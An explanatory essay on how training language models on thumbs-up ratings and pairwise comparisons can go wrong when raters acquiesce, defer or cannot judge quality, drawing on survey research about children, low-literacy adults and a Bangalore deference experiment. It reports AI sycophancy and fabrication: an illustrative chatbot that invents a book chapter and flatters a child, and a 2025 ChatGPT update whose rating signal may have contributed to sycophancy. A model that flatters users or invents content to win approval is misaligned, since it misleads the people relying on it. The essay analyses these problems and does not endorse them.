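# Training AI on ratings from people who rate uncritically or cannot judge quality

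## How people's ratings train a language model

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rating may be a thumbs up, a score or a choice between two answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what people rate highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works only if the ratings reflect how good the answers are. Some raters approve of whatever they see, some give the rating they think somebody wants, and some cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. What a model learns from these raters depends on how training uses their ratings.

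Suppose a ten-year-old has to write about chapter six of a novel for class, but she has not read it. She asks a chatbot what happens in the chapter. The chatbot was never given the book's text, but it replies warmly with an invented scene in which a dog goes missing. It also tells her that she asks great questions, and she gives the reply a thumbs up.

### From a rating to a reward

Developers train a language model in two stages before they use people's ratings. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers that people wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives two reasons for then training on ratings. For qualities such as tone or politeness, there is often no single correct answer to imitate, and people find it much easier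 to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

The developers collect comparisons by having the model answer the same prompt more than once. The prompt might be the girl's question about chapter six. The answers differ because the model picks its words with some randomness. Answer A is cheerful but made up. Answer B says that the model does not know the chapter and asks her to photograph a page. A rater reads both and picks the one they think is better, which makes a pairwise comparison. Other raters do the same for many other prompts.

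Next the developers fit a reward model. This is a second model, usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, and its job is to predict people's ratings. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs the answer's reward. The usual link between rewards and raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

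Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's, and the adjustment is larger when the model had given the winner a low probability. If the reward model gave the honest answer B an 88% chance and the girl picks A, the adjustment is proportional to 0.88. If it had given A the 88% chance, the adjustment would be proportional to 0.12. Adding ten points to every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards, as Liu and colleagues note. Comparisons can therefore rank A above B without showing that either answer is good.

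In the last step, the developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers with no person involved, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that scored well. Because the reward model is imperfect, the developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty proportional to how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. The penalty limits how far the reward model's mistakes can shift the language model, but it does not correct them. If the reward model scores cheerful made-up answers above honest admissions of ignorance, training still moves the language model towards made-up answers, though less far than it would without the penalty.

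One child's choice has little effect, because the reward model learns patterns from many comparisons. Its only input is the text of prompts and answers. If raters regularly prefer warm, specific answers over admissions of ignorance, the model will probably also give high scores to warm, specific answers about books that no rater has heard of.

The Bradley-Terry formula also makes strong assumptions about raters. The reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, with no term for the rater, so the formula assumes that everybody judges on the same scale of quality with the same amount of random error. Under this assumption, raters disagree only by chance, and an even split means that the answers are equally good. Mistakes should be common when the answers are close in quality and rare when one is far better. But a child who has not read chapter six can only guess between an accurate summary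 and an invented one, however much they differ in accuracy. Adults can easily be in the same position. The running example in Liu and colleagues' survey is a real comparison from the PRISM dataset, in which two models were asked who the South African president was. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater rightly preferred the second answer, but somebody who does not follow South African politics could have judged the two only by their manner.

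### Ratings that users leave

A comparison needs two answers to the same prompt, and the girl saw only one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most feedback in practice also rates a single answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that can use such feedback, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). It is based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO doesn't use a reward model. For each rated answer, it measures how much more likely the model has become to give that answer since training began, and compares this with a baseline for how far the model has drifted overall. A thumbs up pushes the measure above the baseline and a thumbs down pushes it below, along an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. In models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched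 or beat direct preference optimization, a standard method that learns from pairs. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it still did better after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples. Unbalanced data needs reweighting, however. By their rule of thumb, if users leave four thumbs up for every thumbs down, each thumbs down should count between 2.7 and 4 times as much as a thumbs up. Because the curve flattens, a rating loses its influence where the rest of the data has pushed hard the other way, which guards against misclicks. This helps little if most children approve of invented chapters, because few ratings then push the other way. The experiments also used research datasets, largely comparisons split into single ratings, and ratings from a live product may be messier.

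A paid rater follows written instructions and judges answers that the developer has chosen, whereas a user who presses a thumb rates an answer to their own question, by their own standards, and only if they feel like it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, argue that this is an advantage, because expert raters working to guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. They have a point, especially when the user can test the answer. A programmer who has run the code knows whether it works, while a paid rater reading the same exchange can only guess. The girl cannot test the answer she was given until her teacher marks the homework, long after she has pressed the thumb.

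Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the hearts that people can attach to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. The researchers assembled a million training examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and marked every answer without a heart as a zero. An answer that a user hated therefore got the same mark as one that nobody reacted to. The hearts clustered in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them as a friendly goodbye.

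The resulting reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a 0.95 correlation with the change in how often real users gave hearts. This is strong evidence that user ratings are predictable, but it doesn't show that the answers were right. Han and colleagues write that, used alone, the reward model would mainly capture positive tone. They also found that it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, since users seldom react warmly to a refusal. The honest answer B in the girl's case is close to a refusal. In training, they combined this reward model with separate ones for helpfulness and safety, both built on comparisons by expert raters.

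It can also be unclear what a user is rating. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report in *Who's in Charge?* that the thumbs users give Anthropic's chatbot Claude apply to whole conversations. A thumbs up at the end may therefore reflect something several answers earlier. Written reactions can be unclear too. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies a small model that learns from its users' reactions. A language model reads each reaction first and is instructed not to treat thanks for the effort, settling for the result or silence as a clear verdict.

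Some widely used models are trained partly on user ratings. OpenAI has said that its ChatGPT update of 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this signal may have contributed to the model's sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### Who uses chatbots and who rates them

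Many children use chatbots and so could leave such ratings. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, found in March 2026 that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI of any kind, 74% had used it for schoolwork. Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 54% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for schoolwork by autumn 2025. In the UK, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) found that 56% of those aged 8 to 17 used AI, a broader category than chatbots.

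Children who would find AI's answers hardest to check also use it somewhat more. In the Common Sense Media survey, 55% of children who found maths hard to learn used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 46% of the others. Only 35% of all the children surveyed knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Ofcom likewise found that few children questioned the accuracy of AI tools.

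Much less is public about adults who read with difficulty or use a chatbot in a second language. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, breaks down ChatGPT use by region, self-reported age and whether first names are typically masculine or feminine, but gives no figures for literacy or first language. The closest indirect evidence is in *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, which estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, with faster growth in lower-income countries. This is weak evidence about literacy, because the people who adopt ChatGPT in poorer countries may well be the best educated there.

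Users rarely rate responses. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 professional developers using Google's internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers left a thumbs up or down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Companies seldom publish the share of users who ever rate, but we can estimate a limit from the Google numbers. The 372 developers gave about 200 ratings, so at least 170 or so of them, nearly half, rated nothing in nine weeks. Written praise is scarce too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in 1.25% of users' messages, and attributes this to satisfied users often just ending the conversation.

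The few ratings people give are mostly favourable, at least for Claude. Sharma and colleagues sampled 563,612 ratings from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that 79.8% were thumbs up. They warn that raters are self-selected and may press the button mainly when an answer is notably good or bad. By contrast, a sentiment classifier that Nam and colleagues ran on the developers' messages labelled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, possibly because complaints, unlike compliments, help to get a better answer. All these figures are totals for everyone sampled, so they cannot show what share of ratings comes from children or from adults with low literacy.

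Ratings are also only one of several things that shape a model in 2026. OpenAI's statement on its 2025 update, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), describes training that starts from a written document of principles, the Model Spec, and uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply it. Sharma and colleagues mention training data that a model generates from a written constitution, but say that human feedback still plays a central role. Liu and colleagues list AI feedback, in which a model does the rating, and verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests. Automatic checks replace human raters for much of mathematics and programming, but there are none for a chapter of a children's novel or for most personal advice. People's ratings therefore probably matter most in the areas where mistakes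 in the ratings are hardest to catch.

### What a thumbs up can mean

The girl could have given the invented chapter a thumbs up for several reasons, and the log would look the same each time. She may have been agreeing regardless of what was on the screen, which survey researchers call acquiescence. She may have been deferring, giving the answer she believed the chatbot, its maker or her teacher wanted. Or she may have tried to judge the answer and been unable to. A girl who knew the scene was invented, and liked it because she wanted a funny story, would leave the same rating, but because of a difference in values rather than a failure. These reasons would lead to different ratings only if something about the situation changed.

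| Why she approves | What would change her rating |
| --- | --- |
| Acquiescence | Very little about the answer; she would also approve of one that contradicted it |
| Deference | A different person asking, or a belief that nobody minds a thumbs down |
| Inability to judge | Reading the chapter, or help with checking the answer |
| Different values | None of these; she knows the facts and still prefers the answer |

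Real raters will often combine uncritical approval, deference and inability to judge. A child who cannot judge an answer has more reason to defer to whoever seems to know. This can be sensible, and Sharma and colleagues note that children appropriately defer to their parents' guidance. But a deferential rating mostly reflects who seems to be in charge and gives little information about the answer. A pairwise comparison removes part of the problem because the rater can't approve both answers. A rater who would have approved of everything then has to choose on some other basis, such as which answer came first. However, the comparison may not reduce the effects of deference or inability to judge.

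A rater's discernment is how much more often they approve of good answers than of bad ones. Someone who approves of 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones has a discernment of 75 percentage points. Someone who approves of 80% of both has none, and their thumbs up gives a reward model no information about quality. These two raters can still have the same overall approval rate. If four in five answers are good, both give a thumbs up 80% of the time, almost the same as the rate in the Claude sample. Telling them apart requires ratings of some answers whose quality is already known.

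## Adults who agree with or defer to whoever is asking

Survey researchers have studied acquiescence for more than sixty years because it distorts any questionnaire that asks people whether they agree. They have measured it mostly in interviews and surveys, where someone expects an answer. How far their results apply to a thumbs button depends on why people say yes. People who agree out of politeness to an interviewer might stop when there is no interviewer, but people who agree to get the question over with probably would not.

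### Why people say yes

The psychologist Jon Krosnick argues that people agree because it takes less work. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), he proposed that when a careful answer would take a lot of thought, some people give one that is merely good enough, which he called satisficing. His later review, *Survey Research* (1999), divides careful answering into four steps: understanding the question, searching memory, forming a judgement and choosing a response.

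In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps but do them badly. Suppose a patient has to agree or disagree that "the doctors here explain things clearly". Most people start by looking for reasons why a statement is true. The patient thinks of a visit when the doctor was clear, and if she is tired, she may stop before she remembers the visits that left her confused. In strong satisficing, people skip the searching and judging and pick whatever sounds reasonable. They often pick "agree", because agreeing is more polite than disagreeing.

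Other researchers attribute acquiescence more to the person than to saving effort. Many psychologists saw it as part of an agreeable personality. Sociologists thought people may endorse what they take to be the interviewer's view, out of courtesy and respect for somebody of higher status. Krosnick found that about as many studies failed to find more acquiescence among lower-status people as found it. The evidence for saving effort was better. People acquiesce more when a question is hard, when they are tired and when the researcher has encouraged them to guess. They also acquiesce more on the telephone than face to face, though if status were the reason, they should defer at least as much to an interviewer in the room. Krosnick suggests that people feel more accountable in person and so try harder. But saving effort doesn't explain everything, because people do not acquiesce more on topics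 that matter less to them or when they are less confident of their opinions.

Acquiescence is only partly a stable trait. Krosnick reports that people's tendency to acquiesce correlates at about 0.75 over one month but only 0.35 over four years. Within one sitting, acquiescence on different sets of agree/disagree questions correlates at 0.34 on average, and on yes/no questions at 0.16. People also answer more consistently on questions that come close together, which suggests a passing mood. A developer who marked some raters as yes-sayers after one session would therefore be measuring partly their mood and partly how hard the questions were.

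### Measuring acquiescence

To measure acquiescence, researchers split respondents at random into two halves. One half gets a statement and the other gets its reverse. Say 60% of the first half agree that "the answer was accurate", and 55% of the second half agree that "the answer was not accurate". Random halves should hold much the same opinions, so if everybody answered according to their opinion, the two shares would add up to about 100%. They add up to 115%, and the extra 15% is the acquiescence rate:

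a = share saying yes to the statement + share saying yes to its reverse − 1

This works because the real opinions cancel out. Suppose a share a of people say yes to anything, and a share p of everyone else believes the statement. Then the share of people who say yes to the statement is a + (1 − a)p, and the share who say yes to its reverse is a + (1 − a)(1 − p). These add up to 1 + a, whatever p is, so researchers can find a without knowing what people believe or whether the statement is true. They can then calculate p, which in the example is (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.85, or about 53%, compared with the 60% who said the answer was accurate.

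The formula misses some kinds of uninformative answers. People who say no to everything cancel out people who say yes to everything, so *a* is the difference between the two groups. People who answer at random say yes half the time to either version, so they add nothing to *a*, although their answers are just as uninformative.

Acquiescence averages about 10% in the studies Krosnick reviewed. Across ten of them, 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven others, people responded to both statements, and 22% agreed with both while 10% disagreed with both.

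People can also contradict themselves for reasons other than acquiescence. Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, discuss carelessness, such as skimming past the word "not", and difficulty in working out what agreeing would mean. An introvert can easily confirm "I am introverted", but "I am not extroverted" takes more steps. In their worked example, a person with a true score of 14 out of 40 on a ten-question scale gets half of the questions wrong. The score comes out at 24 or 25 whether the cause is acquiescence, carelessness or difficulty with the wording, so the score alone doesn't show which it was.

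Missing the "not" can make a too high or too low. Somebody who misses it would answer yes to both versions if they believe the statement and no to both if they don't. If 10% of people miss it, the formula gives a value for a that is 6 points too high when 80% believe the statement and 6 points too low when only 20% do. Mixing widely believed and widely doubted statements largely removes this error. But if people read with difficulty, a single reversed question may measure their reading as much as their acquiescence.

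### The dispute over education

For decades, survey researchers found more acquiescence among people with less education. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, trace the concern to 1960, when Campbell and colleagues warned that acquiescence could undermine research on authoritarian personalities. If a questionnaire treats agreement with its statements as a sign of authoritarianism, people who agree with everything will look authoritarian. Later experiments found that changes in wording affected the most educated people's answers the least.

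In 2023 the political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts also seemed to find that less educated people were more likely to agree with a statement regardless of what it said. They had asked 2,055 Americans, surveyed through the online platform Lucid, whether statements about the 2016 presidential election were true or false. Some respondents saw "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and others saw a statement that he did not.

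However, Lucid had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, meaning "None of the above". The real scale had eight categories, and the analysis treated education as an ordinary number, so those 14 people counted as having thousands of steps less education than anybody else and almost entirely determined the fitted line. Cruz and colleagues noticed the mistake. When they removed the 14 people, the link reversed, and people with postgraduate degrees acquiesced the most. Hill and Roberts (2025), in a correction to *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, kept their main conclusion but asked readers to reverse the one about education, calling the new result surprising and in need of further study.

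Cruz and colleagues tested several explanations. Some Lucid respondents might have made up their degrees and paid no attention to the questions. Educated people might half remember the events and defer to the researchers on the details. They might also be less willing to admit ignorance. In the original survey, 32% of postgraduates answered "Not sure", compared with about 45% of people with a high-school education or less. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on Lucid and 3,036 on Bovitz–Forthright, a higher-quality panel that could check people's stated education against its own records. They added statements about the 2024 election, a short test of political knowledge and an attention check, and gave only a random subset of respondents the "Not sure" option.

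Acquiescence averaged about 12 percentage points on the Lucid platform and 5 on the better panel, compared with nearly 15 in the original survey. On Lucid, each step up the education scale again added about a point, but education made no difference on the better panel.

One statement falsely claimed that the city manager of Springfield, Ohio, had confirmed credible reports of people there eating pets. The reversed version said that he had denied them. Among Lucid respondents who said they had postgraduate degrees, the wording shifted agreement with the false claim by nearly 25 points. On the better panel, it made no significant difference at any level of education.

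The other explanations found little support. Political knowledge did not correlate with acquiescence, and on the better panel educated people did not acquiesce more, with or without a "Not sure" option. Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and fraudulent respondents had produced the link, which seems right because it disappeared completely on the better panel. Among Lucid respondents who passed every attention check, the link with education was weaker but still present.

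This is a concern for anyone who recruits raters online, because a company that used such a platform to recruit people with postgraduate degrees would have got the group that acquiesced most on average.

The better panel also shows that people can be unable to judge a claim without being acquiescent. Roughly 35% of its members with a high-school education or less accepted the false claim about Springfield, compared with roughly 25% of postgraduates. Since the wording made no significant difference, this gap arose because the less educated members were mistaken more often, not because they were more acquiescent.

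Education may still affect acquiescence. The better panel's margin of error is wide enough that acquiescence could be a few points higher among the least educated adults than among the most educated. The panel also probably includes few adults with low literacy, because participants have to read the statements on a screen.

Education may matter more when there is a live interviewer. Conrad and colleagues, in *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews*, studied interviews that test how people understand survey questions. When interviewers suggested an interpretation and asked about it, people tended to affirm it. People who got no suggestions volunteered other interpretations over four times as often. Both effects were stronger among younger and less educated people.

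### Deference in Bangalore

*"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports a human-computer interaction (HCI) experiment that measured how far people's ratings can depend on who is asking. Its task was much closer to rating a product than a political survey is. The researchers interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, of whom 250 drove auto rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis) and 200 were students at the Indian Institute of Science, an elite graduate institute.

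Each man watched a 21-second music video on two identical smartphones, one after the other. The interviewer said she was trying to improve video players and that one of the phones used her new player. She asked for his honest opinion on which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. One interviewer was a local woman who had grown up in the neighbourhood and spoke Kannada, the local language. The other was a white foreign woman, who needed the local interviewer to translate for the drivers but not for the students, who spoke English.

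Some men saw two identical videos. For others, the interviewer's video was visibly worse, with a resolution of 120 by 90 pixels instead of 640 by 480 and half the frame rate. A third group compared the good and bad videos without the interviewer claiming either as hers. Each combination in the table had 50 men.

| Men interviewed | Interviewer | Identical videos: hers / other / same | One degraded video: degraded / good / same |
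| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers | Foreign, with translator; one video is hers | 35 / 7 / 8 | 27 / 19 / 4 |
| Drivers | Local; one video is hers | 19 / 9 / 22 | 18 / 29 / 3 |
| Drivers | Claims neither video | not tested | 4 / 38 / 8 |
| Students | Foreign; one video is hers | 25 / 11 / 14 | 10 / 38 / 2 |
| Students | Local; one video is hers | 24 / 14 / 12 | not tested |
| Students | Claims neither video | not tested | 1 / 47 / 2 |

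When the videos were identical, only 8 of the 50 drivers correctly told the foreign interviewer that they were the same. Another 35 preferred her video, and 7 preferred the other one. The students also favoured the interviewer's video, but by a smaller margin.

The degraded video gives stronger evidence, because most drivers could see that it was worse. Only 4 of 50 chose it when the interviewer claimed neither video, but 27 did when the foreign interviewer said it was hers. Among the students, the number rose from 1 to 10, but most still chose the good video.

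These were pairwise comparisons, so having to choose between two options did not protect the ratings from deference. Suppose a developer had fitted a reward model to the drivers' choices, leaving out drivers who saw no difference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the good video would score about 2.25 points higher when the interviewer claimed neither video, but the degraded video would score about 0.35 points higher when the foreign interviewer claimed it. Deference can therefore reverse the ranking of good and bad outputs, whereas raters who approve of everything mostly make the two harder to tell apart.

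The men also gave reasons, many of which sounded expert. One student who had watched two identical videos praised the better frame rate and reduced blur on the interviewer's phone. Dell and colleagues think the men genuinely believed her video was better. That may be true of many of them, but people can also find reasons for an answer they gave out of politeness. One man told the interviewer that he had given his honest opinion and asked her not to be cross if it was wrong. Either way, a detailed comment is poor evidence that a rating is sound.

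Chance could hardly explain the rise from 4 drivers to 27, but it could explain the 27 to 19 majority for the degraded video. The difference between the foreign and local interviewers was barely statistically significant for the degraded video and not significant for the identical videos.

The experiment also cannot show why the foreign interviewer had more influence. The drivers may have been responding to her status, or to the presence of two people instead of one. There was only one foreign interviewer and one local one, so something particular to either woman may have mattered. All the respondents were men in a single city, and deference to foreigners is not universal. As Dell and colleagues point out, research in rural Kenya suggests that people there may be suspicious of outsiders. An interviewer who presented a product as her own might make it less popular there.

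### Low literacy and intellectual disability

Rickshaw drivers in Bangalore usually have some high-school education, so the experiment is weak evidence about adults who can barely read. The evidence on those adults is thinner and comes mostly from fieldwork. Hirmer, Leonard and colleagues (2021), in *Building Representative Corpora from Illiterate Communities*, draw on years of collecting spoken data in rural areas of low-income countries. They warn that people may say yes because they think it will please the visitor and bring benefits to their community. For example, visitors who say they want to build a school will probably hear a lot about how much people value education.

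Saying yes like this can be sensible. The villagers may understand the question and say yes because they want the school. Giving a chatbot a thumbs up rarely brings the rater such a benefit, so this motive should matter less in chatbot ratings.

Hirmer and colleagues don't measure how common the behaviour is. They cite the economists Rachid Laajaj and Karen Macours, who tested standard questionnaires on farmers in western Kenya. Laajaj and Macours found that answers to personality questions depended partly on the wording and on people's habits of answering. Dell and colleagues describe research on a related problem in Indonesia, where patients' reluctance to criticise made it hard for government health workers to collect useful satisfaction data. The researchers there suggested asking patients what had happened instead of what they thought of it.

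Studies of people with intellectual disabilities have looked more closely at why people say yes. In *When in Doubt, Say Yes* (1981), Carol Sigelman and colleagues reported that many interviewees said yes to both of two contradictory questions, and that those with lower IQs did so more. In a 2002 review, Mick Finlay and Evanthia Lyons argued that the questions were often at fault. Interviewers used complicated grammar or asked for judgements that people could not make, and people said yes to get through. Their answers therefore did not necessarily show submissiveness, even though many people with intellectual disabilities spend their lives under the authority of carers and staff.

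The wider survey evidence supports Finlay and Lyons. Krosnick found that people of all kinds acquiesce more when questions are hard, and acquiescence is linked much more consistently to weaker cognitive skills than to low status. But difficulty cannot explain the Bangalore result. Deciding which video looked better was easy, and most drivers got it right when the interviewer had no stake in the answer. It seems that difficulty and deference can each lead people to agree when they shouldn't, and that easier questions would mainly reduce the agreement caused by difficulty.

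Adults who read with difficulty can find it hard to rate a chatbot, even when the question is as simple as "Was this helpful?" Rewording the question would not make this easier, because answering it properly may mean reading several paragraphs and noticing what is missing from them.

### From an interviewer to a thumbs button

A user who gives a thumbs up or down in private has no interviewer to please. That should remove some of the deference, and it is encouraging that the drivers judged well when the interviewer claimed neither video. But users don't rate under that neutral condition. They know that the answer came from the same product that is asking for the rating, so every answer is like the phone with "my new player". Whether that matters when no interviewer is present probably depends on the user, since some people treat the chatbot itself as an authority.

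Acquiescence to save effort should also be less common among chatbot users than among survey respondents, who are expected to answer every question. Chatbot users can ignore the rating button, and the developers in Google's study did so on more than 99% of turns. Somebody who wants to save effort will usually leave no rating. This kind of acquiescence is more likely when the product interrupts people to ask for a rating, and even more likely among paid raters, who have to judge a long series of answers. Paid raters may also take other shortcuts. According to Krosnick, people who rate many things on one scale sometimes give them all the same score. When the order of written options affects the result, people favor the early ones.

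However, privacy does not remove weak satisficing. Krosnick cites evidence that people at first believe what they read and reject it only after further thought. Someone who reads a fluent answer and stops before looking for problems may sincerely think it is good, and nobody is there to make them feel accountable for checking. The higher acquiescence in telephone interviews is some evidence that people are less careful when they are more distant from the asker.

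Nobody can estimate how common acquiescence is from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings alone, because the formula needs a reversed question. Using the 5 or 12 points from the American surveys would also be risky, because those figures come from true-or-false questions about politics. A company could estimate acquiescence directly by asking a random half of its users whether an answer was good and the other half whether it was bad.

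Testing for deference would require a different experiment, such as a version of the Bangalore one without an interviewer. Low-literacy adults could rate good and bad chatbot answers alone on their own phones. A random half would learn that the company asking for the ratings had made the chatbot, and the rest would believe the company had no stake in the result. None of the studies described here did this.

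The nearest experiment with low-literacy adults measured how many questions they answered, not whether they agreed with or deferred to whoever was asking. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared ways of surveying 315 married women in rural India, 38% of whom had no formal schooling. The ten questions covered subjects such as contraception and whether the women could spend small sums without permission. On average, women answered 46% of the questions when a local volunteer read them aloud from a paper form, 74% when a plain automated voice asked them by telephone, and 89% when an AI voice used local dialect and made encouraging sounds. Maurya did not assign the methods at random, so differences between the volunteers or the women may explain part of the gap.

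The women may have answered more questions because they could speak more freely without a neighbour listening, or because they found it easy to keep agreeing with a friendly voice. None of the questions had a reversed version, so the completion rates don't show whether the answers were more honest.

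## Children as raters

Children have more reason than most adults to go along with whoever is asking, because they know less, they depend on the adults around them, and adults often ask them questions to test them. Even so, the habit of simply saying yes mostly fades around the time children start school. Other habits last longer, and some continue into the teens.

### Saying yes and repeating the last option

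In *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?*, Fritzley and Lee (2003) ran four experiments in which they asked children aged 2 to 5 yes-no questions about familiar and unfamiliar objects. Some questions were impossible to understand. Two-year-olds consistently said yes too often, and results for three-year-olds were mixed. Four- and five-year-olds showed no bias when they understood the question. When they didn't understand it, they tended to say no, whereas adults tend to agree more when a question is hard.

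Other researchers have found that yes-saying lasts longer. Peterson and Grant (2001) asked preschoolers questions, half of which had yes as the right answer, and both younger and older children leaned towards yes. In *Interviewing preschoolers*, Mehrani and Peterson (2017) asked 177 Iranian children aged 2 to 6 about eight household objects, wording some questions positively and others negatively. The children tended to give whichever answer the wording suggested, which looks more like compliance than a preference for yes.

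Offering two options avoids yes-saying, but very young children tend to choose the second option when they answer aloud. In *Cake or broccoli?*, Sumner, DeAngelis and colleagues (2019) asked 24 children of about two to make choices for a cartoon bear, such as whether its shirt should be red or yellow. They later asked the same questions about a second bear, with the options in the opposite order. The children chose the second option 85% of the time when they answered aloud and 52% of the time, close to chance, when they pointed at stickers. The researchers only held up the stickers if a child had not answered the spoken question, so the two kinds of answer came from different situations.

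Sumner and colleagues think memory explains why children favour the second option, since the last words a child heard are the easiest to repeat. In a second experiment, three- and four-year-olds chose between made-up names for toys, such as "Stog" and "Meeb", and favoured the second name more strongly when the names were longer. In transcripts of parents talking with their children, two-year-olds favoured the second option but three- and four-year-olds did not. Peterson and Grant's preschoolers did not favour it either, choosing the first and second options equally often.

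A five-year-old might use a product that reads two chatbot answers aloud and asks which is better. Remembering two paragraphs is much harder than remembering "cake or broccoli", so the two-year-old's habit of choosing the last option could return. Shuffling the order would stop the habit from favouring either answer, but the ratings would still lose information. If 70% of choices repeated the last option and the other 30% went to the better answer, the better answer would win only 65% of the shuffled comparisons.

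### When an adult asks again

Children also change their answers when somebody repeats the question. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which children as young as four changed more than a quarter of their answers and became less accurate. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that changing an answer can reflect a reasonable inference about the adult, rather than poor memory or confusion.

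Suppose a child guesses which of two cups hides a sticker, and an adult who knows the answer asks, "Is that your final guess?" If adults are quick to praise right answers but reluctant to call an answer wrong, the question is a hint. Say the adult confirms 80% of right guesses and asks again after the other 20%. After a wrong guess, she says so 30% of the time and asks again 70% of the time. The child had no idea where the sticker was, so her guess started with a 50% chance of being wrong. Once the adult asks again, the chance is:

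P(wrong | asked again) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20) ≈ 78%

She should switch cups. If the adult doesn't know where the sticker is, the question contains no information and the chance stays at 50%.

Some evidence suggests that mothers behave like this. Bonawitz and colleagues studied home conversations with children aged 2 to 6 and found 226 answers that the mother followed up. She confirmed the answer in 64% of cases, rejected it in 12% and prompted the child to answer again in 25%. These percentages alone don't prove a reluctance to criticise, because the children may usually have been right.

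The researchers then ran three experiments with 4- and 5-year-olds. The children changed their answers more often when the adult repeating the question knew the answer than when she did not. Poor memory or confusion could not explain that difference, because both would affect their answers equally whether or not the adult knew.

Asking a young rater for the same rating twice is therefore a risky way to check her reliability. If she thinks the chatbot knows the right answer, she may take the second request as a hint that her first rating was wrong and change it. Bonawitz and colleagues cite a possible remedy from a study in which four-year-olds changed their answers less when the interviewer explained why she was repeating the question.

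### Agreement from kindergarten to the late teens

*Measuring kindergarteners' motivational beliefs about writing* (Takada, Lemons and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 110 California kindergarteners with an average age of five and a half. The children listened to ten statements and answered each by circling one of four thumbs, from pointing down (definitely disagree) to pointing up (definitely agree). The scale looks a lot like a chatbot's rating buttons. Three statements were optimistic, such as "I think I can keep getting better at writing words", and seven were discouraging, such as "If a word is hard to write, I stop writing it".

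At least a third of the children tended to agree with everything. The adults giving the survey judged that 35 children had not understood it, 36 might not have and 38 clearly had. Among those who had not understood, "definitely agree" was the most common response to both the optimistic statements (54%) and the discouraging ones (49%). The children who clearly understood definitely agreed with the optimistic statements 84% of the time and definitely disagreed with the discouraging ones 52% of the time. However, the adults had seen the children's answers and may have taken contradictory ones as a sign of confusion, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

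Fritzley and Lee's confused five-year-olds said no, whereas the confused children in this survey agreed. Confusion evidently doesn't always bias children's answers in the same direction, and the format of the question probably matters. Seven months later, Takada and colleagues tried a different format with 38 of the children. An adult described two characters with opposite attitudes to writing, and the child said which one was more like them. The adults judged that 87% of the children clearly understood and that none failed to understand. The children were older by then and had spent most of a year at school, so the format may not explain all of the improvement. The answers were also less consistent with one another than in the first survey.

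From about age ten, children can complete ordinary questionnaires, but they differ widely in how they use the scale. *The Developmental Psychometrics of Big Five Self-Reports* (Soto, John and colleagues, 2008) analysed self-report personality questionnaires from a large internet sample aged 10 to 20. The questions were written at roughly an 11-year-old's reading level. Some young people mostly agreed with the statements and others mostly disagreed, whatever the statements were about, and these differences were larger at younger ages. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* (Primi, Santos and colleagues, 2021) reports that the differences were greatest from 10 to 12, fell by about half by 18 and then matched adult levels. Researchers found the same pattern among public school pupils in Brazil.

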